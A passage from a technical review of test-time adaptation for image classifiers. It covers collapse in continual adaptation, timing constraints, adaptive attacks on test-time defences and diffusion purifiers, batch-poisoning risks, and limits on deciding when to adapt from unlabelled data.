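Suppose the true means are 0 and 2, and a fifth of the inputs that the classifier assigns to the lower class belong to the upper one. The inputs assigned to the lower class then average about 0.4, which pulls the estimate of the lower mean from 0 to 0.02. The boundary, midway between the two estimates, moves from 1 to 1.01, so slightly more of the upper class falls below it and the next average is slightly higher. When Hoang and colleagues kept relabelling 10% of the correctly recognised upper-class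 inputs as lower-class, the classifier eventually assigned everything to the lower class. Without this extra error it stayed accurate, so collapse requires mistakes that keep recurring in the same direction.

Real networks collapsed in a similar way. On CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA came to label almost every animal a deer and most vehicles aeroplanes. Classes with similar features in the source model were the most likely to merge.

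RDumb avoids collapse by returning to the source model after every 1,000 images, but this also discards what the model has learned. PeTTA, Hoang and colleagues' method, measures how far the average features of each class have drifted from their original values. As the drift grows, it slows the updates and pulls the weights more strongly towards the source model. At a drift score of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, updates run at a fifth of their normal rate. PeTTA stayed stable for all 20 passes, but it needs feature statistics from the training distribution and isn't guaranteed to prevent errors from accumulating.

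Guha Majumdar and Saha found no collapse for Tent or EATA on a stream of 256 batches, but a stream that short can't rule out a later one. Hoang and colleagues ran RoTTA for 80,000 batches of continuously changing corruptions. Its error averaged 85% between batches 6,701 and 13,400, just above the source model's 83%, and later reached 100%. Re-estimation avoids this risk if it starts afresh with each batch. In the 256-batch stream, its accuracy under Gaussian noise was 72.46% both times the noise appeared.

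### Uneven changes and harmless ones

Re-estimation applies one correction to the whole image, so it can do harm when only part of the image has changed. Burns and Steinhardt covered the outer three quarters of each picture with a black border. The border lowers the average of many features, and re-estimation raises them everywhere to compensate, including in the unchanged middle. Accuracy fell from 65.0% to 52.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.6% to 11.8% on TinyImageNet.

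Mixing different corruptions in one batch also violates the assumption of a shared change, but it does not always hurt performance. When Nado and colleagues combined up to 19 types of corruption, re-estimated statistics still worked better than stored ones.

Training-time augmentation can create a harmless difference between training and test images, and correcting for it by re-estimation can lower accuracy. On clean CIFAR-10 images, re-estimation lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 92.8%. The network had trained on randomly shifted crops with black padding along the edges, so its stored statistics reflected padding that the test images didn't have. When Burns and Steinhardt calculated the new statistics on test images with the same random crops, accuracy returned to 94.8%. The same mismatch may explain some of the small losses under mild corruption in the 75-condition study, though nobody has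 tested this.

Their remedy is not always an improvement. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by a further 3.1 points but lowered it on ImageNet-C by 3.6.

### Spurious cues

Suppose, as in the TACT example, that a model has learned to associate brightness with buses, but at test time the buses are dark and the lorries bright. If the two classes remain equally common, the brightness feature keeps the same mean and variance, so re-estimating them changes nothing. Tent can make the model more confident in its mistakes. If the model gives a dark bus a 0.8 probability of being a lorry, reducing the entropy pushes that probability towards 1.

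*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* measured harm from cues of this kind. In the later tests on CivilComments, updating the weights barely helped, while TACT helped far more because its users knew which cue to remove. So progress on this failure has come from knowing more about the shift rather than from using unlabelled data better.

### Models without batch normalisation

Most transformers use layer normalisation, which calculates a mean and variance from each input's own features, both in training and at test time. These models therefore store no training statistics to re-estimate.

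Schneider and colleagues compared three versions of ResNet-50 using a corruption error scaled so that AlexNet, an early image network, scores 100%. Two versions without batch normalisation scored 72.0% and 72.4%. The standard version, which uses batch normalisation, scored 76.7% without adjustment and 62.2% after its normalisation statistics were re-estimated. Batch normalisation thus makes a network somewhat more vulnerable to corruption, but re-estimating the statistics can more than make up for this.

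Users can still update the weights of other models. According to *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), updating only the scales and offsets of the normalisation layers works best for convolutional networks such as ResNet, but updating all the weights works best for vision transformers.

### Natural shifts and large pretrained models

ImageNet-V2 is a set of new test images collected by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as possible, but models do worse on it. Re-estimation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on it from 62.0% to 58.3% in tests by Nado and colleagues, and from 63.2% to 60.9% in those by Burns and Steinhardt. The new photographs do not differ much in colour or texture, so the stored statistics still fit, and a small batch only gives a noisier estimate of them. When Burns and Steinhardt included the training crops in the estimate, accuracy rose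 slightly, from 63.2% to 63.8%. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that fool standard networks, accuracy barely changed in Nado and colleagues' tests, from 1.80% to 1.87%.

Test-time adjustment works better on other natural shifts. In the comparison with TACT, updating the weights brought a large gain on the tissue slides of Camelyon17. A change of stain or scanner tends to alter every slide in a similar way, and normalisation can reverse that kind of change. So whether a shift affects all inputs alike seems to matter more than whether it is natural or synthetic.

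Large-scale pretraining removes much of the benefit of test-time adjustment, even on synthetic corruptions. Schneider and colleagues compared versions of ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet, using the scale described above.

| Model and training data | Stored statistics | Re-estimated statistics |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, ImageNet only | 66.6% | 56.7% |
| Same size, 3.5 billion Instagram images first | 51.7% | 51.6% |
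| Larger version, 3.5 billion Instagram images first | 45.7% | 47.3% |

Nado and colleagues likewise found that re-estimation harmed a network pretrained on 300 million images. They suggest that such a large collection already contains many blurred, dark or noisy pictures, so its statistics are more reliable than those of a small test batch. If so, pretraining works like a very broad form of augmentation.

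Both results date from 2020 and concern convolutional networks. The more recent tests of CLIP and SigLIP used other methods, but their gains also tended to shrink as the starting model improved. A gain measured on an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 is therefore a poor predictor of the gain on a large modern model.

### Choosing the settings without labels

Published results also depend on settings such as the learning rate. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* identified this as a serious weakness in 2023, because a user without test labels cannot see which setting works best. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński (2024) tested several ways of choosing settings without test labels. These worked reasonably well in most cases, but only approaches that used a few labelled test examples or pretraining data worked consistently. Only one adaptation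 method did well under every selection rule, and it returns to the source model at every step.

*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* recommends choosing settings on the four extra ImageNet-C corruptions reserved for this purpose and keeping those settings for every other dataset. It found that, with careful tuning, very simple methods can match sophisticated ones.

### When computing time counts

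Most of these comparisons don't limit how long a method can spend on each batch. In 2023, Alfarra and colleagues proposed an online evaluation in which new batches arrive as fast as the source model can process them. If a method takes 2.4 times as long, an unadapted or earlier version of the model handles the next two batches. Under this rule, simple, fast methods often beat slower ones that are more accurate when time is unlimited.

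*Tempora* sets deadlines in milliseconds and counts every batch that misses its deadline as wrong. Its main tests use ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with batches of 64 on a consumer graphics card. The source model takes 39 milliseconds per batch, re-estimation 41, Tent 97 and ETA 98. CMF, the most accurate method when there is no time limit, takes 160. The table gives the percentage of all images that each method classifies correctly within the deadline.

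| Method | No time limit | New batch every 160 ms | Every 80 ms | Every 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Re-estimated statistics | 31.7% | 31.7% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 42.9% | 42.9% | 34.9% | 16.6% |
| ETA | 48.4% | 48.4% | 39.2% | 18.7% |
| CMF | 49.1% | 48.9% | 23.9% | 11.5% |

At the fastest rate, ETA correctly classifies 45.6% of the images it processes, but it processes only 41% of all images, so its overall accuracy is 18.7%. It would need 75% accuracy on the images it processes to equal re-estimation. Tent and CMF do worse than no adjustment.

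*Tempora* also models a user who waits for each answer and values it less the later it comes. An answer's value is 1/(1 + d/(T − λ)), where d is the extra delay, λ is the source model's normal time and T is the waiting time at which the value halves. If T is 50 milliseconds, ETA's extra delay of about 58 milliseconds cuts the value of each correct answer to 0.15. ETA then scores 7.2% and re-estimation 28.4%. If T is one second, ETA scores higher, at 45.6% against 31.7%.

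A third test limits the total extra computing time and freezes the model when that time runs out. With a one-second limit, Tent, ETA and CMF all score below 1%, largely because of how they are coded. They discard the stored batch statistics at the start, and time runs out before they have seen enough batches to replace them. When Sreeram and colleagues kept the original statistics, ETA's score under impulse noise rose from 0.5% to 22.7%.

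Without a time limit, CMF performed best on 10 of the 15 corruptions and ETA on none. Across 240 combinations of corruption and time limit, ETA performed best in 103 and CMF in only 29. The best choice also depends on the model and the hardware. For ViT-B/16, NEO was most often the best method under a time limit, though it never was without one. NEO subtracts a running mean from the last hidden features, which adds almost no delay. On a Raspberry Pi, a small computer without a powerful graphics card, the best methods changed again because the gradient steps in Tent and ETA are relatively slower there.

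## Does test-time adjustment hold against an attacker who knows of it?

Good results on fog or noise are weak evidence that a test-time correction will hold against an attacker. A correction that works on a thousand foggy photographs will probably work on the next thousand, because fog does not change in response to the defence. An attacker who knows how the correction works can look for a change to the image that gets past it.

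In the earlier example, an attacker moved a bus from (7, 7) to (4, 10), and the controller returned it to the diagonal line of clean states. An attacker who knows of the controller can instead move the bus the same distance to (4, 4). That point is on the line, so the controller does not correct it, and the classifier labels the bus a lorry.

An evaluation tests a defence against attackers who know about it if the attacks target the whole system, including the test-time adjustment. Many published tests instead use transferred attacks, in which the testers alter images to fool the undefended model and then feed the same images to the defended one. This measures protection only against attackers who don't know about the defence. The altered images often lie just past the undefended model's decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can move them back to the correct side.

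A default in the AutoAttack software can inflate a defence's score further. AutoAttack returns the original image if it can't fool the undefended model, or if that model was already wrong, so when the undefended model is robust, most of the transferred images are unaltered. One defence, SODEF, scored 60.9% on images transferred this way, but 52.2% when the testers also transferred the altered images that had failed to fool the undefended model.

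### Nine defences re-measured

The SODEF figures come from *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022), which re-examined nine defences on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy when attacks can change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, or up to 2 for CLC-NN. The last column compares each defence's inference time with that of the underlying model.

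| Defence | Reported | Re-measured | Underlying model alone | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLC-NN (corrects hidden states) | 34.5%* | 5.6% | 0% | 59× |
| SODEF (passes features through a layer with stable end states) | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| HD (shifts the input to weaken unstable predictions) | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-Adversary (shifts the input towards the predicted class) | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
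| Self-supervised purification (makes predictions for altered copies agree) | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0% | 518× |
| ATLD+ (shifts the input until a second network rates it clean) | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| AID-Purifier (does the same in more steps) | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Contrastive purification (makes features of altered copies agree) | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| ADP (adds noise, then removes it with a generative model) | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0% | 176× |

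*Croce and colleagues' own reproduction. The original paper reported 50%.

Every reported score was too high, and four of them fell by more than half. SODEF, HD, AID-Purifier and contrastive purification scored below the models they were meant to protect. Three of these losses are only 1 to 2 points, which is small for tests on about 1,000 images, so those defences may have had no effect. AID-Purifier's loss of 5.5 points is harder to attribute to chance. A correction can do harm by pushing a correctly classified image over a nearby boundary, and a second network gives the attacker something else to exploit.

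Anti-Adversary could not have helped even in principle, because it makes the model more confident in whatever it already predicts, which almost never changes the prediction. It reported a gain because the high confidence removed the signal that common attack programs follow. Under an attack that uses only the predicted labels, accuracy was 66.6% with or without the defence, and transferred adversarial images lowered both scores to 63.7%.

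ADP is the main exception, since it raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 0% to 33.7%. The adversarially trained models in the same study still scored well above that, and they need no extra computation at inference.

### CLC-NN under an aware attacker

Croce and colleagues had to train their own ResNet-20 and search for some undocumented settings because the original models were not public. Their version, with linear regions, scored 89.1% on clean images and 34.5% on images made to fool the network without its controller. An attack that accounted for the controller's corrections lowered the latter score to 9.5%, and a stronger version lowered it to 5.6%.

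A rough estimate of how CLC-NN's controller responds to the input was enough to defeat it. CLC-NN's designers had argued that an attack by someone who knew of the defence was infeasible, because the attacker would have to drive the controller's corrections to zero and also work out how every step of its optimisation responds to the input. The corrections do not have to be zero, because a controller can make large corrections and still end with the wrong answer.

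The reproduction isn't exact and doesn't cover the autoencoder version, but the designers' later tests of self-healing networks against an attacker who knows of the defence support the same conclusion.

### How to test such defences

Croce and colleagues call their results disappointing but still consider test-time defences promising. They suggest that the extra computation these defences need could become a strength if it forced the attacker to use even more. They recommend testing each defence in several ways, including attacks on the complete system, comparing it with the underlying model, and weighing it against the computation it needs. An attack designed for the defence should do at least as well as one that ignores it, and if it does worse, the test is probably faulty.

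Testing has improved unevenly since then. *ATAC* (2025) introduces a method that corrects CLIP's image features, and tests both this method and a rival against attacks designed for each. But *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) found that many robustness tests rely on unverified programs and unequal computing budgets.

### Diffusion-based purification

Most of the later debate concerns purifiers such as DiffPure. DiffPure rebuilds each image with a diffusion model, as DDA does, but its purpose is to remove an attacker's changes. Testing it properly requires tracing each pixel's effect through many random steps, which takes a lot of memory. Earlier evaluations therefore used approximations, which weakened their attacks.

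Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, avoided this by recomputing intermediate steps instead of storing them. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 42.75%, against the 70.64% its designers reported. A related purifier scored 35.29%. A third, which uses an energy-based model, had a reported score of 54.9%, but a slightly modified version scored 6.08%.

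On ImageNet, with a limit of 4 brightness levels, DiffPure's score with ResNet-50 fell from a reported 40.93% to 22%. This test used only 100 images, so the margin of error is about 8 points either way.

The same study shows that a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. An attack using one common approximation left DiffPure with 80% to 86% accuracy, depending on how the predictions were scored. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) reports 89.07% for a newer purifier under this kind of attack. The paper also uses other attacks, but the 89.07% figure is little evidence that the purifier is secure.

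Randomness also complicates scoring the defence, because a purifier may rebuild the same image differently each time. If each attempt has a 20% chance of producing a wrong answer, an attacker who can submit the image ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer* that testing a single purification understates this risk.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) measured robust accuracy with corrected attack programs. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17.19% when a single wrong answer in ten purifications counted as a failure, and 39.45% when the system took a majority vote over the ten. MimicDiffusion, a newer purifier with a reported accuracy of about 92%, fell to between 2.7% and 4.3% under the stricter rule and to about 26% to 28% with voting. Its original evaluation had left out the route by which the input influences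 the rebuilt image.

The way a defence is scored can also make it look weaker than it is. An earlier attack cut DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%, according to its developers. When Du and colleagues reran that attack and combined 50 purifications of each image, accuracy was 61.57%.

These studies also cast doubt on the usual explanation of purification, that the diffusion model returns an attacked image to the region of natural images. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes most of the protection to randomness, which makes it harder for an attacker to find a change that works every time. Kassis and colleagues argue that an attacker can steer the diffusion model itself to produce an image the classifier gets wrong.

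Simpler corrections have done no better. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read web pages as images. On 60 pages from a web shop, an attacker who knew of the defence reduced accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3% against JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% against added noise.

Keeping the choice of purifier secret may not help much either. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) designed attacks against one purifier and tried them on eight others. The attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, even when they could change brightness by at most 4 levels. However, all the systems used the same classifier, and the attacker had full access to it.

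As of 2026, purification has held up better than CLC-NN against attackers who know of it, but far less well than its designers claimed. Two independent teams found that DiffPure keeps about 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against small pixel changes when it combines predictions over several purifications. Future attacks may lower that figure. In *Keep It Real* (2025), one attack on a diffusion purifier left accuracy at 69%, but another, which took two days on two high-end graphics processors, cut it to about 28%.

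### Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarially trained models have done better under comparable tests. Three that Croce and colleagues attacked directly scored 45.0%, 59.2% and 63.0% on CIFAR-10 at the same 8-level limit, against roughly 40% for DiffPure. The two higher-scoring models also classify an image in a single pass. The comparison isn't exact because the studies used different test images and classifiers. DiffPure does better on clean images, with 93.3% in Du and colleagues' tests, against 88.0% for one of the adversarially trained models in the earlier study.

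Attacks also transferred less easily between adversarially trained classifiers. In Wang and colleagues' tests at the 4-level limit, direct attacks on four such classifiers succeeded 14% to 42% of the time, but attacks made for one succeeded against another only 5.8% of the time on average. The difference from purification is probably smaller than these figures show, because these attacks used fewer steps than those on purifiers and the classifiers had different designs.

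The advantage also depends on the kind of attack. Kassis and colleagues tried smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels. They limited how different the image looked rather than how much any one pixel changed. Purifiers scored between 0% and about 3%, even with majority voting, and an adversarially trained model scored 0.78%. *TARO* (2026) presents a purifier that is substantially more robust to this attack, while standard ones score 0.0%. The purifier's own designers produced that result, just as CLC-NN's designers produced its first figures.

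### Hostile inputs in a test batch

When a method pools information over a batch, an attacker who alters one image can also change the labels of others. Suppose a batch contains ten images of vehicles in fog, five buses with a window score of 4 and five lorries with a score of 1. The re-estimated batch mean is 2.5, and the classifier labels all ten correctly. If an attacker replaces one lorry with an image that scores 30, the mean rises to 5.4. The five unaltered buses now fall below the mean, so the classifier labels them lorries.

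Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, showed that this works on real networks. They used batches of 200 images and tried to make the model give one untouched image a particular wrong label. On ImageNet-C, 10 hostile images were enough in more than 92% of trials for all six adaptation methods. When the model only re-estimated its statistics, the attack succeeded in 99.5% of trials with 10 hostile images and 80.8% with 5.

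Attackers can also aim for general damage. Putting 20 hostile images in each batch raised the error rate on the untouched images from 47.8% to 79.0%. Training with AugMix lowered the success rate of the targeted attack with 10 hostile images only from 99.5% to 98.4%. An attack using 32 images with almost invisible changes still succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

These tests assume that the attacker knows the model's weights and can see the other images in the batch. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) calls access to the current weights unrealistic, especially because they keep changing during adaptation. This objection is weaker for methods that only re-estimate batch statistics, because their learned weights stay fixed. In a later test on Tent, an attacker who knew only the original weights still succeeded 53.7% of the time, compared with 72.4% for one who knew the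 current weights.

Methods that treat each input separately, such as DDA and CLC-NN, avoid this risk. So would reusing the statistics of one trusted batch.

### Making batch statistics harder to manipulate

Wu and colleagues found several partial remedies. Starting from an adversarially trained model cut the attack's success rate by about 80% when there were 8 hostile images, but with 32 the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. They also blended the test statistics with those from training, which the attacker can't change. In the last few layers they used only the training statistics, as Burns and Steinhardt did to handle changed class proportions. Together, these two changes lowered the success rate against an ordinary model by about 50%, with little loss of accuracy on corrupted images.

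*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the batch mean with the median. An attacker who controls a single value can move the mean as far as they like, but if they control fewer than half the values, the median stays between the smallest and largest of the others. For example, changing the 5 in 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 50 raises the mean from 3 to 12 but leaves the median at 3.

The table compares the two for models that only re-estimate batch statistics. The attacker controlled one fifth of the images in each CIFAR-10-C batch and one tenth in each ImageNet-C batch.

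| Measure | Dataset | Batch mean | Batch median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of targeted attack | CIFAR-10-C | 83.9% | 19.2% |
| Success of targeted attack | ImageNet-C | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| Error on untouched images under general attack | CIFAR-10-C | 31.0% | 22.3% |
| Error on untouched images under general attack | ImageNet-C | 81.5% | 69.7% |
| Error without attack | CIFAR-10-C | 14.9% | 15.2% |
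| Error without attack | ImageNet-C | 66.6% | 69.6% |

The median gives strong protection against targeted attacks, but performance on ImageNet-C drops by about 3 points when nobody attacks. On CIFAR-10-C, a general attack still raises error by about 7 points. Protection also weakens as the attacker controls more of the batch. With 80 hostile images out of 200, the targeted attack on CIFAR-10-C succeeds 38.3% of the time.

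The theorem behind the method guarantees less than these results suggest, because the values the attacker has not altered may be far apart. In the fog example, replacing one lorry with an image that scores 30 moves the median from 2.5 to 4, which puts every bus exactly on the boundary. Real features rarely form two such tight groups. MedBN still calculates the variance as an average, which an extreme value can inflate. Park and colleagues tried a median there too, but accuracy dropped substantially.

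Their main attack takes the median into account, which makes the test stronger than one that uses a transferred attack. But another attack, which they designed specifically to get around the median, succeeded against Tent with MedBN only 7.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% for the main attack. By Croce and colleagues' standard, this is a warning sign that a better attack may exist.

Newer attacks are also harder to notice. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes one that makes the model misclassify only inputs carrying a chosen trigger, while its other predictions look normal. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) claims robustness only to transferred attacks and describes an attacker who fully knows the defence as an open challenge.

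## Can unlabelled data show whether to adjust at all?

A test-time adjustment can raise accuracy on one batch and sharply lower it on the next, so users would like a rule for when to adjust. Suppose a batch contains only vehicles with window scores near 4. They may be buses in fog, in which case doubling the scores corrects the source model's errors. Or they may be lorries of a new design with larger windows, photographed on a clear day, in which case the source model classifies them all correctly and doubling the scores makes every answer wrong. A rule based only on the scores has to treat both batches the same way.

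Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When Is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable from Unlabeled Evidence?*, turned this into a general limit. If two equally common situations produce the same evidence with the same probabilities but require different actions, every rule based on that evidence chooses wrongly at least half the time on average. A larger selector trained on more data can't do better, because its input lacks the information needed to tell the two situations apart.

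If the evidence differs somewhat between the two situations, the error rate is at least (1 − V)/2, where V is the total variation distance between the two distributions of evidence. For example, suppose a rule uses only whether the model's average confidence is low, which happens in 60% of batches in one situation and 40% in the other. Then V is 0.2, and the rule is wrong at least 40% of the time. If each wrong choice lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points, the average loss is at least 4 points.

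Jhawar and Wang acknowledge that this is a classical statistical argument, which they apply to test-time methods. The argument also depends on how common each situation is, and knowing this can make up for weak evidence. If 95% of such batches came from fog, a rule that always doubled the scores would choose wrongly only 5% of the time.

A reliable choice is possible when the same action is best in every situation that could have produced the evidence, even if the labels and error rates are unknown. Better evidence can also help, since the photographs themselves would probably show the fog. But in some cases even complete knowledge of the input distribution is not enough. Jhawar and Wang construct two worlds in which three kinds of input appear in the same proportions, 45%, 25% and 30%, but have different labels. Adapting the source model lowers the error from 56.25% to 25% in one world and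 raises it from 21% to 52.75% in the other.

### Keeping or recentring a threshold

A simple model shows how the best action depends on batch size. Two equally common classes have a feature that is normally distributed around −μ and +μ with variance σ², and the source model puts its threshold at 0. At test time, every feature moves by δ. If the threshold stays at 0, the error is

½[Φ(−(μ + δ)/σ) + Φ((δ − μ)/σ)],

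where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A small shift helps one class almost as much as it hurts the other, so the error rises only by about cδ², for some constant c.

The alternative is to move the threshold to the mean of n unlabelled test inputs. This removes δ, but the mean of a finite batch is noisy. A single input has variance μ² + σ², where σ² comes from the spread within each class and μ² from not knowing which class will turn up. The mean of n inputs therefore has variance (μ² + σ²)/n. A threshold that is off by e adds about ce² to the error, so recentring adds c(μ² + σ²)/n on average, whatever the shift. The two costs are equal at

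δ ≈ √(μ² + σ²)/√n.

Recentring is better than keeping the original threshold only when the shift is larger than this critical value. Jhawar and Wang prove that there is exactly one critical shift for every batch size. With μ = 2 and σ = 1, the critical shift is about 0.45 for a batch of 25 inputs and 0.22 for a batch of 100. With 25 inputs, recentring gives an error of about 3.4% at every shift, while the original threshold gives 2.3% when there is no shift.

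The critical shift is also the standard error of the batch mean, so when the true shift is close to this value, the batch can't reliably show whether it is above or below. A wrong choice then adds little error, because the error is nearly the same with or without adjustment.

Larger batches reduce the noise but do not show why the mean has shifted. In the next table, the batch is large enough to make noise negligible, and the mean is 1 in both cases.

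| What has changed | Class means | Error with threshold at 0 | Error with threshold at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature has moved by 1 | −1 and 3 | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| 75% of cases are now positive | −2 and 2 | 2.3% | 11.9% |

When positive cases become more common, the best threshold falls to −0.27 because a borderline input is now more likely to be positive. Recentring raises the threshold instead, which is the same error that re-estimating batch statistics causes on a motorway full of lorries.

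The variance is 5 in the first row and 4 in the second, so it can separate these two cases, but only if the spread within each class has stayed the same. If σ² had risen from 1 to 2 in the second row, the variance would be 5 in both rows, and the user would need to examine the whole shape of the distribution. Each richer kind of evidence removes some ambiguities, but only under assumptions about what else could have changed.

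### The same images in a different order

A rule based on averages over a whole stream gives the same answer whatever order the images come in. The results of the methods it chooses between may depend on that order, since Tent, for example, updates the model after every batch. Jhawar and Wang tested how often the order changes which action is best. They made 270 pairs of streams from CIFAR-100-C, a version of CIFAR-10-C with 100 classes. Both streams in a pair contained the same images, one in random order and the other in correlated order.

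The comparison covered five options: keeping the source model, re-estimating its normalisation statistics, Tent, and two newer methods, DeYO and ROID. The best option changed with the order in 157 of the 270 pairs. On DomainNet-126, which contains photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches, it changed in 33 of 36 pairs.

Jhawar and Wang then trained selectors to choose an option using the source model's outputs. They trained the selectors on streams where the best option was known from the labels, and tested them on corruptions or style changes absent from those streams. In the table, extra error is the average difference from the best option's error, in percentage points.

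| What the selector uses | CIFAR-100-C, extra error | CIFAR-100-C, best option chosen | DomainNet-126, extra error | DomainNet-126, best option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always keeps the source model) | 4.98 | 50.2% | 1.93 | 45.6% |
| Statistics that ignore order | 1.25 | 65.0% | 1.93 | 45.6% |
| Changes along the stream as well | 0.31 | 76.6% | 0.03 | 93.3% |

The best version of MORPHEUS, an earlier selector that ignores order, had an extra error of 1.17 points on CIFAR-100-C. Selectors that ignore order had to fail on the paired streams because they cannot distinguish the two streams. The informative results are how often the best option changed and how well information about order restored the right choice.

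DomainNet-126 was an easy test because a selector had to do little more than recognise correlated order. Keeping the source model was best in all 36 correlated streams, and ROID was best in most of the 54 shuffled ones. Eleven numbers describing how the source model's outputs varied along the stream were enough to recognise the order. When Jhawar and Wang instead randomised the conditions on CIFAR images, the selector that tracks order lost its advantage. Its extra error was 0.34 points, compared with 0.21 for MORPHEUS.

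The best option also depended on batch size. In a subset of the CIFAR-100-C tests, it changed half the time when the batch size went from 200 to 20. A selector trained under one set of conditions may therefore fail under another, even if it uses no labels once deployed.

### How long recovery takes

Updating a model can also help eventually, but too slowly to be useful before conditions change again. In *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) study this delay for methods that update weights. They define recovery complexity as the number of batches after a shift until the excess error stays below a tolerance ε with a chosen probability.

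The delay depends on how well the loss that a method can calculate without labels, ψ, stands in for the true loss ℓ. Zhou and colleagues assume that the gradients of the two losses satisfy

∇ψ · ∇ℓ ≥ α‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ.

A larger α means that a step that lowers ψ also lowers ℓ more strongly, while ζ allows for systematic disagreement between them. If ζ is zero, recovery takes at least on the order of

C/(Bα²ε)

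batches. B is the batch size, and C is 1 for independent inputs and rises as successive inputs become more alike. If C is 5, a batch of 100 images is worth only 20 independent ones. Plain gradient descent comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit under the assumptions of the analysis, so a cleverer update rule could gain little without more information.

In a simulation, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the recovery time from 77 batches to 19, and raising the batch size from 4 to 16 cut it from 82 to 19. These delays add up when shifts are frequent. Suppose a stream of 1,000 batches has ten stable periods, and the model needs 20 batches to recover in each. If the error still exceeds the tolerance 5% of the time after recovery, the upper bound on how often it does so across the whole stream is 25% of batches.

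Excess error here is measured from the nearby model with the lowest ψ, which may not have the lowest true error, so recovery does not guarantee reaching the best nearby model. The possible gap between the two models grows with ζ/α, and waiting longer does not close it. Zhou and colleagues also state that no algorithm can recover if ζ is too large, but their theorem proves that a small ζ is sufficient for recovery, not that it is necessary.

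Their tests on ImageNet-C suggest that the direction of the gradient matters in practice. With images in random order, the alignment between Tent's loss and the true loss was 0.171, and Tent raised accuracy by 14.66 points. In the most strongly correlated order, alignment fell to −0.028 and Tent lowered accuracy by 12.65 points. Across datasets, the size of the alignment did not reliably predict the gain. Tent gained 23 points on CIFAR-10-C, where alignment was 0.066, but 14 on CIFAR-100-C, where it was 0.705. Calculating the alignment also requires the test labels, so a user can't check it before deciding whether to adapt.

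### Raising an alarm without labels

Users who can't predict whether an adjustment will work can still watch for signs of failure. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) developed an alarm for this in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*. It goes off when a lower bound on the adapted model's average error so far exceeds an upper bound on the source model's error on ordinary data by more than a set tolerance.

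The lower bound relies on the model's uncertainty, which is 1 minus the probability of its most likely class. Suppose the model is uncertain about 40% of the test inputs, and that in labelled data from the training distribution it was uncertain but correct on 10%. If it is uncertain but correct on no more than 10% of the test inputs, it must be wrong on at least 30% of them. If the upper bound on the source error is 20% and the tolerance is 5 points, the monitor raises an alarm because 30% exceeds 25%. The full method also allows for sampling error. After each update, it resets the uncertainty threshold by running the adapted model on 1,000 labelled examples from the training distribution.

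The monitor's probability of a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, 20% in the experiments, however long the stream runs. This guarantee assumes that inputs on which the model is uncertain but correct become more common only if confident errors also become common enough to offset them. Checking that assumption requires labelled test data, so the monitor is still subject to the limit on unlabelled evidence.

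The assumption held in most of the tests. The alarm did not go off on ordinary ImageNet images or on satellite images whose error rose but stayed within the tolerance. Under severe noise, it went off within 25 batches for all the adaptation methods in the main comparison. It also went off when Schirmer and colleagues made Tent collapse by setting its learning rate too high, so that the model put every image in the same class.

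Uncertainty worked poorly as a monitor for T3A because the way T3A rescales its class prototypes makes uncertainty more similar across inputs. The distance to the nearest prototype gave a tighter bound, so users have to choose a monitor that suits the adaptation method.

An alarm also can't show whether to adjust, because it compares the adapted model on new data with the source model on old data, not with the source model on the same new data. If the source model's error on old data was 20%, an adaptation that cuts the error on new data from 80% to 50% would trigger an alarm, although switching it off would return the error to 80%. An adaptation that raises the error on new data from 20% to 23% would stay within the tolerance and trigger no alarm. The alarm is better suited to deciding when to take a model out of service and retrain it.

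### Spending a few labels on the choice

A few labels from the test data can supply the missing information. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents PORTAL, which uses these labels to choose between several sets of predictions for each batch. In its main tests on PACS, the candidates came from the source model, the same model with re-estimated batch statistics, and versions of both that average the predictions for an image and its mirror image.

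PORTAL works as follows:

1. Record every candidate's predictions before asking for any labels.
2. Divide the batch into images that people may label and images on which the chosen candidate will be used.
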